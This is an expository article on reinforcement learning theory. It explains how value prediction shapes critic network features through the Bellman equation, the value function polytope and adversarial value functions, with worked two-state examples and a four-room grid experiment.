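# How Value Prediction Shapes the Features of Critic Networks

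## Value functions, critic networks and learned features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers it receives after its actions that score the outcome. Many agents contain a component that only estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Researchers call a neural network that does this a critic, and the network that chooses the actions an actor. Some agents have no separate actor. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced on seven video games, picks the action with the highest estimate.

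A critic computes a few hundred intermediate numbers, called features, between its input and its forecast. Nobody specifies what these features should represent. Training adjusts them to make the forecasts accurate, so they depend partly on the training target. How much they depend on it is still a research question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that the way predictive features emerge under temporal difference learning, the most common training method, "remains poorly understood".

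### Environments, policies and values

The theory mostly uses a finite Markov decision process, an environment with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state a probability for each action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

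*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.

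With the policy fixed, one can average over its actions and write the state-to-state probabilities as a single square matrix P, whose rows each sum to one. The rewards and the values become vectors r and V with one entry per state. Now split the return into its first reward and everything after it. Everything after it is γ times a return that starts from the next state, and the expected value of that return is V at the next state. So

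V = r + γPV,

which is the Bellman equation. Moving the last term across gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by P only averages its entries, so γP strictly shrinks the largest of them, no nonzero vector x can satisfy x = γPx, and I − γP has an inverse. Hence

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The inverse is called the successor matrix, and it equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, so the successor matrix's entry for the pair (s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s. Each column is also the value function for an environment that gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in all others.

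An example environment has two states, a hall and a room. The agent always moves from the hall to the room and then stays there. The reward is 1 per step in the room and 0 in the hall, and γ = ½. Then P has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), the successor matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and V = (1, 2). Summing the discounted rewards directly gives the same values. The room's value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the hall's is half that because the same rewards start one step later.

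All this holds for one policy. A different policy has a different P and usually a different V, so each environment has a set of value functions, and that set has a definite shape. DQN-style training is more complicated because it predicts the return of the best action, and the policy being evaluated changes with the predictions.

### A critic in two parts

Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a deep critic as a "two-part approximation". The first part maps a state to a vector of d features, by any nonlinear route. The second part takes a weighted sum of those features. Stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ, put the weights in a vector w, and the critic's predictions for all states are

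V̂ = Φw.

In older work, an engineer chose the features Φ and the algorithm adjusted only the weights w. A deep critic learns both at once from a single error signal.

Real networks fit this description. The last hidden layer of the 2013 DQN had 256 rectifier units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and it fed a linear layer with one output per action. Its features therefore depend on the state alone, and each action has its own w. Critics for continuous control usually take both the state and the action as input, so Φ has one row for each state-action pair. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses critics of this kind with four hidden layers of 512 units.

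Researchers single out the last hidden layer mostly because the mathematics is manageable there. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that any layer could serve as "the representation", but the route from an earlier layer to the output is nonlinear and the equations may have no tractable solution. The choice also has some practical support. In *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017) periodically replaced the last-layer weights of a DQN with a regularized least-squares solution computed on the existing features. On the three Atari games whose learning curves they compared, the modified network did significantly better than plain DQN. They attributed the gain mainly to the large batch of data used for each solution.

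The last layer may not be the easiest to interpret. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) looked for maps of space inside agents trained to navigate and found the clearest examples in the first fully connected layer on the actor's side, directly after the network's memory. Theorems about Φ do not apply to such layers.

### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets

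The true V is unknown during training, so the critic is trained on an estimate of it. Monte Carlo regression uses observed returns as the estimate. The policy runs to the end of an episode, the discounted rewards that followed each state are added up, and the critic's predictions are fitted to those sums by squared error. This is supervised learning with noisy labels. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to train a critic that helps control a vibrating beam.

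Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the episode to end. For each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, it

1. computes the current prediction for s;
2. computes the prediction for s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r, which gives the target;
3. treats the target as a constant and adjusts the weights so that the prediction for s moves towards it.

Using the network's own predictions in the target is called bootstrapping. The hall and the room show why the third step uses a "stopped gradient". Suppose the critic predicts 0 for the hall and 1 for the room. The agent walks from the hall to the room and receives no reward, so the target for the hall is ½ and the critic should raise its prediction there. But lowering the prediction for the room would also shrink the gap between 0 and ½. Unrestricted gradient descent would do some of both, even though the room's prediction is already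 below its true value of 2. Stopping the gradient keeps the update from lowering the room's prediction as a way to close the gap.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, write out how the rule changes the two parts of the critic, Φ and w. Let δ = r + γPΦw − Φw be the vector of errors, one per state. With small steps, Φ changes in proportion to δwᵀ and w changes in proportion to Φᵀδ, so the feature vector of each state moves along w by an amount proportional to the error at that state. This is an idealization because it lets every row of Φ move freely. In a real network, the rows share weights, the agent visits some states far more than others, and each update uses only a small random batch. Much of the theory of critic features makes similar simplifications.

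Shared weights also create a practical difficulty, because raising the prediction for the hall may also raise the prediction for the room, which changes the target. DQN addresses this with a target network, a second copy of the critic that supplies the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes how the algorithm copies the trained weights into this second network every τ steps and keeps it fixed in between. Many later critics instead blend a small fraction of the new weights into the copy at every step, a method called a soft or Polyak update.

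While the copy stays frozen, the critic is doing plain regression on fixed labels, so the refresh period determines how close it gets to solving each regression before the labels change. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows that for critics with fixed features, a period of one gives ordinary Q-learning, and a very long period approaches a method that solves each regression completely before starting the next. Lee proves convergence for sufficiently long periods, but only under explicit conditions on the features and the step size. In the experiments in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), which used tables instead of networks, learning sometimes failed with short periods, while with long ones it was slow but succeeded.

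Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that Monte Carlo regression and TD learning can arrive at the same V and still favour different features. Explaining their result requires some terms from linear algebra.

### Spans, eigenvectors and singular vectors

Each column of Φ lists one feature's output across all states, so it is the same kind of vector as V. The column span of Φ is the set of vectors Φw that some weights w can produce. If V lies in that span, the critic can represent it exactly. Otherwise, the best squared-error fit is the projection of V onto the span.

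An eigenvector of P is a nonzero vector v for which Pv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If we treat v as a function on states, its expected value at the next state is λ times its value at the current state. The successor matrix has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1/(1 − γλ). The span of one or more eigenvectors is an invariant subspace, which means P maps it into itself.

Singular vectors show which few directions account for most of a matrix's squared size. The first left singular vector is the direction that captures as much as possible of the matrix's columns, the second does the same for what remains, and so on. The left singular vectors are all at right angles to one another, which eigenvectors need not be.

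The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, one that equals its own transpose, also serve as its singular vectors. If P is symmetric, every move is as likely as its reverse. This isn't true of the hall and the room, because the agent never goes back to the hall. The table compares that environment with a symmetric one in which the agent moves to each state with probability ½. Both use γ = ½.

| | One-way (hall to room) | Symmetric |
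|---|---|---|
| Rows of P | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (½, ½), (½, ½) |
| Rows of the successor matrix | (1, 1), (0, 2) | (1½, ½), (½, 1½) |
| Eigenvectors, top first | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |
| Left singular vectors of the successor matrix, top first | (0.53, 0.85), (0.85, −0.53) | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) |

The last two lines agree up to length in the symmetric column but not in the one-way column. This difference matters for a critic that has room for only one feature. The top eigenvector gives the hall and the room the same number, so a critic that uses it must predict the same value for both, whatever its weight. The top singular vector gives them different numbers, so the critic can predict different values.

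### Subspaces, not neurons

Suppose a critic has features Φ and weights w. Choose any invertible d × d matrix A, replace the features by ΦA and replace the weights by A⁻¹w. The new predictions are

(ΦA)(A⁻¹w) = Φ(AA⁻¹)w = Φw,

exactly the old ones. For instance, feature rows (1, 1) for the hall and (0, 2) for the room with weights (0, 1) predict (1, 2). So do feature rows (1, 2) and (0, 2) with weights (−1, 1). The second feature has changed from (1, 2) to (2, 2), going down the column, and the predictions are the same.

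We therefore cannot use prediction error to choose between these critics. They share the same column span, so the theorems describe subspaces rather than what a particular neuron encodes. Lyle and Rowland compare subspaces by the angles between them, which do not depend on the vectors chosen to describe each one. For example, the top eigenvector and the top singular vector of the one-way environment are about 13 degrees apart.

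The argument has limits. Rectifier units never output negative numbers, so a network that uses them cannot produce every ΦA. Training may well favor particular coordinates. For example, after Levine and colleagues trained a DQN on the game Breakout, 96% of its last-layer features were zero. The value target alone would not produce this bias, which comes from the architecture and the optimizer. The matrix A preserves the number of independent directions in Φ, but it can stretch some and shrink others. Unless A is a rotation or reflection, it can also change how fast the critic learns from its next error.

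To predict V perfectly, a critic only needs the column span of Φ to contain V, which is one direction. Bellemare and colleagues point out that a single feature equal to V, with a weight of 1, would be enough, but they reject this as a satisfying representation. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) proves more generally that if a linear readout of rank r yields the optimal values exactly, a bottleneck of r dimensions is enough to represent them. For a single output, r is at most 1. But a critic does not start out with V. Lyle and Rowland note that a bootstrapping critic has to express a sequence of interim value functions on the way to V, and features that can express only V may serve it badly. The question is then what value prediction forces into the features, what it only permits, and what it leaves out.

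## The set of value functions an environment allows

As an agent learns, its policy changes, so its critic has to fit a series of value functions. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which vectors can appear in such a series when the environment is finite. They compute V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r for every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, using that policy's P and r. With n states, each V is a point in n-dimensional space, and together the points form a region called the value polytope.

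### The hall and the room, with a choice

Suppose the agent in the hall and the room can now choose. In either state it can stay or move to the other one. The reward is still 0 per step in the hall and 1 in the room, and γ = ½. Let p be the probability that the agent moves when it is in the hall, and q the probability that it moves when it is in the room. The Bellman equations are

V(hall) = ½[(1 − p)V(hall) + pV(room)],

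V(room) = 1 + ½[qV(hall) + (1 − q)V(room)],

and their solution is

V(hall) = 2p / (1 + p + q), V(room) = 2(1 + p) / (1 + p + q).

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so p and q are each 0 or 1. There are four such policies.

| In the hall | In the room | V(hall) | V(room) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 |
| move | stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay | move | 0 | 1 |
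| move | move | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If we plot V(hall) on the horizontal axis and V(room) on the vertical axis, these are the corners of a quadrilateral. The random policies fill the rest of it. Both values are highest at the corner (1, 2).

Policies that always stay in the room lie on the top edge. One that leaves the hall half the time (p = ½, q = 0) has V(hall) = 0.67, which is above the midpoint of 0.5 because an agent that fails to move can try again one step later, so the failure only delays it. A policy that leaves the hall a third of the time lies at the midpoint.

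### Changing the policy in one state

All the policies on that top edge agree in the room and differ only in the hall, and their value functions lie on a straight line segment. Dadashi and colleagues proved in their line theorem that the same is true, for any number of actions, of any set of policies that agree in every state except one state s, where the action probabilities are free to vary. One end of the segment is at least as good as the other in every state, and policies that are deterministic in s produce both ends.

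To see why, take two policies that differ only in s, with value functions V and V′. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V′ − V = (I − γP)⁻¹[r′ − r + γ(P′ − P)V′].

The bracket is zero in every state except s, because the rewards and transitions are the same everywhere else. This makes V′ − V a multiple of the successor matrix's column for s. That column doesn't depend on the second policy, so all the value functions lie on one line. Its entries are the expected discounted visits to s from each state, which are never negative. An improvement in s therefore raises each state's value in proportion to those visits.

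The position along the line comes from the Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives the new inverse of a matrix after a change of rank one. A new policy in s changes only one row of P, and that is a change of rank one. If the agent follows the new policy in s with probability μ and the old one otherwise, the formula leads to

V + [μc / (1 − μk)] × (column s of the successor matrix),

where c and k are constants. The fraction only rises or only falls as μ goes from 0 to 1, unless c is zero and nothing changes at all. This is why the ends of the segment belong to policies that are deterministic in s. For the top edge of the quadrilateral, the column is (2, 0) and the fraction is p/(1 + p), which gives the 0.67 again.

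### From segments to a polytope

The set of value functions is closed, bounded and connected, because the set of possible policies has these properties and V varies continuously with the policy. The line theorem also gives a path between any two value functions. If we change one policy into the other, one state at a time, V follows a chain of straight segments, with at most one segment per state.

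Every value function on the boundary belongs to some policy that is deterministic in at least one state. To see why, suppose a policy has a value function V that no such policy shares. In each state, the agent can then shift its action probabilities to move V either way along that state's column of the successor matrix. The matrix is invertible, so its columns are linearly independent. By the inverse function theorem, V can therefore move a little in every direction, which means it lies in the interior.

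Such policies have value functions in a flat place. If the agent always takes action a in state s, then V satisfies

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with the sum running over the next states s′. This is one linear equation in the entries of V, so its solutions form a hyperplane (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three). There is one hyperplane for each pair of a state and an action, and together they contain the whole boundary. Within each hyperplane, Dadashi and colleagues repeat the argument with one more state fixed, until no free states remain. They conclude that the set is a polytope, by which they mean a finite union of convex polytopes.

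That result is surprising because V is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such a map usually turns a flat-sided set into one with curved sides. Gradually blending two policies can trace a curve through value space, but only if the policies differ in more than one state. The boundary pieces stay flat, and the nonlinearity affects only how fast V moves along them.

The example of the hall and the room is too simple to show any of this. The numerators and the denominator in the solution above are linear in p and q, so the value functions of all blends of two policies lie on a straight line, and the set of value functions is convex. The same is true of any two-state environment whose reward depends only on the state.

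### A polytope with a pinch

One of the environments in the appendix of Dadashi and colleagues' paper behaves quite differently. It has two states and γ = 0.9. In state 1, the agent can push, which gives a reward of −0.45 and reaches state 2 with probability 0.3, or wait, which gives a reward of −0.1 and reaches state 2 with probability 0.01. In state 2, it can hold, which keeps it there with probability 0.8, or leave, which keeps it there with probability 0.01. Both actions in state 2 give a reward of 0.5. The action names are not from the paper. Solving the Bellman equations gives these values.

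| In state 1 | In state 2 | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | hold | 0.16 | 1.89 |
| wait | hold | −0.81 | 1.26 |
| push | leave | −2.47 | −1.71 |
| wait | leave | −0.95 | −0.35 |

Pushing is better than waiting only if the agent will then hold state 2 more than about 78% of the time. At that break-even rate, the two actions are equally good, so every policy has the value function (−0.88, 0.46), whatever it does in state 1. The polytope consists of two triangles that touch at this point.

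This shape rules out several tempting assumptions about value polytopes:

- The set need not be convex. Halfway between the value functions for push-and-leave and wait-and-hold is the point (−1.64, −0.22), which no policy produces.
- A corner need not come from a deterministic policy. Both triangles have a corner at the pinch, and an agent can only get there by randomizing in state 2.
- Different policies can share a value function, as all the policies at the pinch do.

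The value function of a deterministic policy need not be at a corner either. Suppose the agent has a third action in both the hall and the room, which is to toss a coin to decide whether to move. Always tossing the coin is a deterministic policy, but its value function is (½, 1½), which is inside the quadrilateral.

Mixing policies can also give poor results here. Push-and-hold is the best policy, and wait-and-leave is worse in both states. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in each state gets (−1.36, −0.36), which is worse in both states than either policy, because it incurs the penalty for pushing half the time and then often leaves.

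In this environment, the two policies at such a crossing both hold state 2 about 78% of the time, contrary to Dadashi and colleagues' remark that they agree in neither state. Two policies with the same value function can differ in a state only if the actions they weight differently there are equally good. With two actions per state, a tie in both states would give every policy the same value function, so the polytope would be a single point.

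### The convex hull and the linear program

Repeated use of the line theorem shows that every value function is a weighted average of the value functions of deterministic policies. The polytope therefore lies inside the convex hull of those points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. The hull can be much larger than the polytope. In a two-state engine replacement problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the polytope has an area of 28.00 and the hull 39.36. In the same problem, the midpoint between the value functions of two deterministic policies is 1.155 away from the nearest value function of any policy.

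Linear programming, an older way to find the best value function, defines another region. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the state values, subject to the condition that V(s) is at least r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. For the hall and the room, the conditions are V(hall) ≥ 0, V(hall) ≥ ½V(room), V(room) ≥ 2 and V(room) ≥ 1 + ½V(hall). The vectors that meet all four form an unbounded region that extends up and to the right and touches the quadrilateral only at (1, 2). Dadashi and colleagues note that, in general, the optimal value function is the only value function in this region. Nearly all the value functions a critic has to fit while the policy improves therefore lie outside it.

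The same policies do form a convex set if we describe them by how often, in the long run, the agent visits each state and takes each action. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains why these frequencies form a bounded convex polytope. Discounted frequencies from a fixed starting state have the same property, and the expected return from that state is linear in them. But V lists the returns from all n starting states, and a blend of policies that gives the average of their returns from one state generally does not give the average from another.

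### Which cells belong to the polytope

Wu and De Loera (2022), in *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, studied how all the hyperplanes together cut value space into convex cells. The linear program uses the same hyperplanes. Wu and De Loera proved that the boundary of the value polytope is a union of such cells. They also conjectured that the polytope never contains just part of a cell, and their pictures and experiments supported this.

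A theorem from the same year settles it. Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, gave an explicit formula for the polytope in terms of half-spaces, one pair for each state and action. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, derive an equivalent test that is easier to use. Take any vector x and compute, for each state and action, the one-step value

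Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′).

A function x is a value function exactly when, in every state s, x(s) lies between the smallest and largest one-step values. If it does, the agent can choose action probabilities in each state that make the one-step values average to x(s). Under this policy, x solves the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so x is the policy's value function.

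For example, let x = (½, 1½), where the first entry is the hall's value and the second is the room's. The one-step values are ¼ and ¾ in the hall, and 1¼ and 1¾ in the room. Each entry of x is halfway between the two one-step values for its state, so x is the value function of an agent that moves half the time in each state. The vector (½, 1) is not the value function of any policy, because its one-step values in the room are both above 1.

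Each hyperplane consists of the vectors for which x(s) equals Q(s, a) for one particular state and action. Moving within a cell crosses no hyperplane, so no x(s) changes from being above some Q(s, a) to being below it. The test depends only on these comparisons, so its result is the same throughout the cell. The conjecture therefore follows from Wang and colleagues' theorem, though they do not discuss it. The argument requires that a cell exclude its edges, because a cell outside the polytope can share an edge with one inside it.

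The test also shows that value estimates can leave the polytope during learning. Value iteration, a classical algorithm, repeatedly replaces each x(s) with its largest one-step value. If it starts from wait-and-leave in the pinched environment, its third update gives (−0.94, 0.61). The one-step values in state 1 are then −0.93 for waiting and −0.88 for pushing. Both are above −0.94, so no policy has this value function. In the engine problem, when value iteration starts from the policy that always replaces the engine, its first thirteen updates lie outside the polytope, by as much as 0.662.

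*Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) calls such cases "pseudo-policies". It uses a different picture, from *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024), in which each action is a vector with its reward as the first coordinate and each policy is a hyperplane through the vectors of its actions. A pseudo-policy is a hyperplane that comes from a list of values but doesn't correspond to any actual actions.

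### Uncertain dynamics and hidden states

The flat sides depend on the transition probabilities being fixed. Wang and colleagues instead study robust values, where an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a given set. They assume that the adversary can choose separately for each state. If we fix the policy in one state, the robust value functions lie on the surface of a cone instead of in a hyperplane. The tip of the cone is the vector with every entry equal to that state's expected reward divided by 1 − γ.

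The robust set is still a polytope if the adversary also chooses separately for each action, from a set with flat sides. If the adversary must choose for a whole state at once, the set can extend beyond the region that the deterministic policies mark out, and the best policy may have to randomize. Wang and colleagues could not find a counterpart to the line theorem. The value functions of policies that differ in only one state may now trace a curve, for which the researchers had no closed-form expression.

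Real agents often cannot tell some states apart. An agent that cannot distinguish the hall from the room must use the same probabilities in both, so p = q. Its value functions cover only the diagonal of the quadrilateral from (0, 2) to (2/3, 4/3), which excludes the best corner. Anderson and Montúfar show that, for such agents without memory, a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the set of value functions, and that the set's boundary can be curved.

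Hidden states can also trap a learner. In the pinched environment, suppose the agent cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and one button means push or hold, depending on the state, while the other means wait or leave. The value functions then form a bent curve from push-and-hold to wait-and-leave, passing through the bad values that result from pressing each button half the time. An agent at wait-and-leave does worse in both states if it presses the first button slightly more often, although pressing it every time would be best. Anderson and Montúfar found the same kind of trap in randomly generated environments. They ran a policy-gradient learner, which improves its policy in small steps, from 50 random starting points in each environment. The runs ended at clearly different values with hidden states but hardly differed with full observation. Giving the agent some memory reduced the spread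 but did not remove it.

### Consequences for features

If a critic evaluates each policy fully before the policy changes, every target is a point in the value polytope. TD learning and Monte Carlo regression on enough data from a fixed policy are both meant to approximate such a point. The targets in DQN-style training can lie outside the polytope because they use the best predicted action, as value iteration does. A critic's predictions can also lie outside it. For example, a critic that starts by predicting zero everywhere is outside the quadrilateral for the hall and the room, where V(room) is never below 1.

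If an agent changes its policy in only k states, a critic needs at most k + 1 features to represent the value functions of all its policies exactly. By the same argument as for the line theorem, each of these value functions equals the first one plus a weighted sum of k columns of the successor matrix. For example, eleven features are enough in an environment with a thousand states where the choice of action matters in only ten.

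However, if the choice of action matters in every state, the polytope usually has as many dimensions as there are states. A critic would then need one feature per state to represent every policy's value function exactly, which would give no compression. A critic with fewer features has to represent some value functions more accurately than others. Bellemare and colleagues deliberately choose which ones to favor by using extreme corners of the polytope as training targets.

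An ordinary critic is trained only on the value functions of the policies its agent goes through, but even a short sequence of policies can require new features. For example, an agent might begin by staying in the hall and moving out of the room, which has the value function (0, 1). A critic with the single feature (0, 1) fits this exactly. The agent then improves its policy in both states and reaches (1, 2). No weight on the old feature can produce that vector, since the prediction for the hall would always be zero. The critic must change its feature or have a second one available. If it switches to the single feature (1, 2), it fits the new target but can no longer represent the old one. If it has two features, any two linearly independent vectors can represent both value functions. The polytope doesn't determine which pair the critic learns, because that depends on the learning rule, the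 network and the data.

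## Features that serve every policy: adversarial value functions

A critic that predicts only one value function V needs only one feature, equal to V, and a critic with a separate output for each action, like DQN, needs at most one feature per action. But Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Value-Improvement Path* that fitting one policy's values perfectly guarantees very little about the next policy's. The critic is guaranteed only to fit a new value function at least as well as the best weighted sum of the old action values does.

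In the hall and the room, the best policy has the value function V* = (1, 2). Suppose a critic's only feature is (1, 2), and it must evaluate an agent that always stays where it is, whose value function is (0, 2). The closest multiple of the feature is (0.8, 1.6), so no choice of weight can bring the squared error below 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8.

Many agents make extra predictions, called auxiliary tasks, from the same features. Lyle and Rowland describe a popular hypothesis that these tasks help because they require the column span to contain more functions than just V. Bellemare and colleagues extended this idea by looking for features that work as well as possible for every policy in an environment.

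### The worst case over all policies

Let Φ have d columns, with d smaller than the number of states. Bellemare and colleagues measure its quality by

L(Φ) = max over policies π of [ min over weights w of ‖Φw − V^π‖² ],

where V^π is the value function of π and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. The weights can change from policy to policy, but the features cannot. The best Φ has the smallest L. This is a minimax problem, because it minimizes a maximum.

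The maximum is over infinitely many policies, but only finitely many of them matter, for these reasons:

1. Fix the features and take the value function V with the largest error. Let e be the error vector that remains after choosing the best weights. It is at right angles to every feature. Let δ be e rescaled to length 1.
2. For this V, the product δ·V (the sum of the entries of V weighted by δ) equals the length of e. For any other value function, the product is at most the length of its own error vector, which is no longer than e. So V maximizes δ·V over the whole value polytope.
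3. A weighted sum like this always reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope's convex hull. Dadashi and colleagues had shown that every value function lies in the hull of the deterministic policies' value functions, so each corner belongs to a deterministic policy.

The largest error over all policies is therefore the largest error over the corners of the hull. Bellemare and colleagues call the value functions at these corners adversarial value functions, or AVFs. They also show that, for almost every choice of δ, exactly one corner gives the maximum. A corner of the polytope that lies inside the hull, such as the point where two triangles touch in the earlier example, is not an AVF.

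The quadrilateral for the hall and the room is convex, so all four of its corners are AVFs. The table gives their squared errors for two critics with one feature each.

| AVF | Error with feature (1, 2) | Error with feature (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.24 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| (2/3, 4/3) | 0 | 0.10 |

The feature (1, 4) has the smallest possible worst error. Its error is exactly 4/17 for both (0, 2) and (1, 2), and turning it towards either one raises the error for the other. It fits the optimal value function worse than the feature V* does, but its worst error is less than a third as large.

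A small L(Φ) also limits the error of least-squares policy iteration, a control algorithm that repeatedly fits the current policy's values with fixed features and then improves the policy. If the algorithm samples all states equally often, the squared distance between V* and the values of its policies eventually stays below L(Φ) times a constant that depends on the environment. Bellemare and colleagues note that features fitted to a single value function lack this guarantee.

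### Interest functions and flows

The vector δ can also serve as a starting point. Choose any weight for each state, positive or negative, and look for the policy that maximizes

δ·V = Σ δ(s)V(s).

Bellemare and colleagues call δ an interest function. If all its entries are positive, the solution is the optimal policy, because that policy has the highest value in every state. If some entries are negative, the policy should have high values in some states and low values in others. These aims can conflict, because a state's value depends on what the agent does in the states it reaches later.

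To resolve the conflict, substitute V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Then δ·V = d·r, where the vector d satisfies

d = δ + γPᵀd

and Pᵀ is the transpose of P. We can picture each state s as a source that emits an amount δ(s), which may be negative. The emissions move through the environment as the agent would and shrink by a factor of γ at each step. The entry d(s) is the total that ever passes through s, including its own emission. Bellemare and colleagues call d a network flow and its equation a reverse Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation computes a state's value from the states after it, whereas this one computes a state's flow from the states before it.

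A policy that maximizes δ·V takes the action with the highest one-step value wherever d(s) is positive and the one with the lowest wherever d(s) is negative. Bellemare and colleagues prove this by splitting the transition matrix, but the line theorem gives a shorter argument. If we change the policy in s alone, V changes by a multiple c of the successor matrix's column for s. The product of δ with that column is d(s), so δ·V changes by c × d(s). Switching to an action with a higher one-step value makes c positive, so δ·V rises if d(s) is positive and falls if it is negative. Where d(s) is zero, the choice of action doesn't affect δ·V.

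For δ = (−1, 1) in the hall and the room, the best policy is to stay in both states, which minimizes the hall's value and maximizes the room's. Nothing flows between the states, so the hall's flow is −1 − ½ − ¼ − … = −2 and the room's is 2. The AVF is (0, 2), and both δ·V and d·r equal 2.

Each of the four AVFs corresponds to a different pattern of signs.

| Interest δ | Flow d | In the hall | In the room | AVF |
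|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | (4, 2) | move | stay | (1, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | stay | stay | (0, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | stay | move | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (2/3, −2/3) | move | move | (2/3, 4/3) |

In the first row, the room has negative interest but positive flow. A high value in the room is slightly undesirable in itself, but the hall can get a high value only through the room, and the hall's interest is four times as large in magnitude. The agent therefore maximizes value in both states.

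### Counting AVFs and finding them

An environment with n states has at most 2ⁿ AVFs. Each corner of the hull is the best choice for a cone of interest functions, and at least one function in that cone gives every state a nonzero flow. For that function, the AVF solves a modified Bellman equation that takes the best action in states with positive flow and the worst in states with negative flow. Each application of this equation shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate solutions by a factor of γ, so each of the 2ⁿ patterns of positive and negative flow has only one solution.

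With |A| actions in each of n states, there are |A|ⁿ deterministic policies, so when there are two actions, the bound on the number of AVFs equals the number of policies. With four actions and 104 states, there are about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies but at most 2 × 10³¹ AVFs. Both numbers are far too large for an exhaustive search.

Finding the AVF for a single given interest function is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Bellemare and colleagues prove this by turning minimum set cover, another NP-hard problem, into a question about AVFs. In minimum set cover, we have a list of sets and must choose as few of them as possible so that together they contain every element. The proof builds an environment with one state per element and one state per set, plus a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives none. From an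 element, the agent can move to any set that contains that element. From a set, it can move to the good state or the bad state, where it stays forever.

With γ = ½, a set has value 1 if it leads to the good state, and an element has value ½ if it leads to such a set. The interest is 1 in each element, −¼ in each set and 0 elsewhere, so each element that reaches the good state adds ½ to the total and each set that leads there subtracts ¼. Covering another element always adds more than an extra set subtracts, so the best policy covers every element with the fewest sets. For the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {4}, covering all four elements with two sets gives a total of 1.5, and using all three sets gives 1.25.

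The AVF is hard to find because the sign of the flow in each state depends on the policy, and the policy depends on those signs. If we knew the signs, repeatedly applying the modified Bellman equation would give the AVF quickly. When every entry of δ is positive, every flow is positive too, and the problem reduces to ordinary planning.

### The four-room experiment

Bellemare and colleagues tested AVFs in a 104-cell grid of four connected rooms. The agent can move in four directions, and it stays in place if it walks into a wall. It receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches a goal in the top right corner, which ends the episode.

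The experiment used 1,000 interest functions with random entries between −1 and 1. For each, it used the environment's exact transition matrix to run 1,000 steps of policy gradient, a method that gradually adjusts the action probabilities. The search sometimes stopped at a local optimum but generally found reasonable policies. A network then learned to predict the resulting 1,000 value functions. It took the cell's identity as input and had a hidden layer of 512 units followed by 16 features, all rectifier units.

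The network minimized the total error over the 1,000 functions instead of the worst error, because a sum is easier to optimize by gradient descent. This changes the solution. In the hall and the room, the single feature that minimizes the total error over the four AVFs is about (1, 3.5). Its worst squared error is 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the feature that minimizes the worst error.

For comparison, Bellemare and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two other targets. One was the value functions of 1,000 random deterministic policies, each with an independently chosen action in every cell. The other was a single value function, that of an agent that always moves at random. They compared the features by eye, using heat maps of the grid:

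- With a single value function, the features looked like that function or its negative. They roughly showed the distance to the goal and little else. Predicting the optimal policy's value function gave similar results.
- The features from random deterministic policies were worse still. A random assignment of actions almost never leads the agent to a distant goal, so these value functions were zero nearly everywhere.
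- The features from AVFs showed rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant cells.

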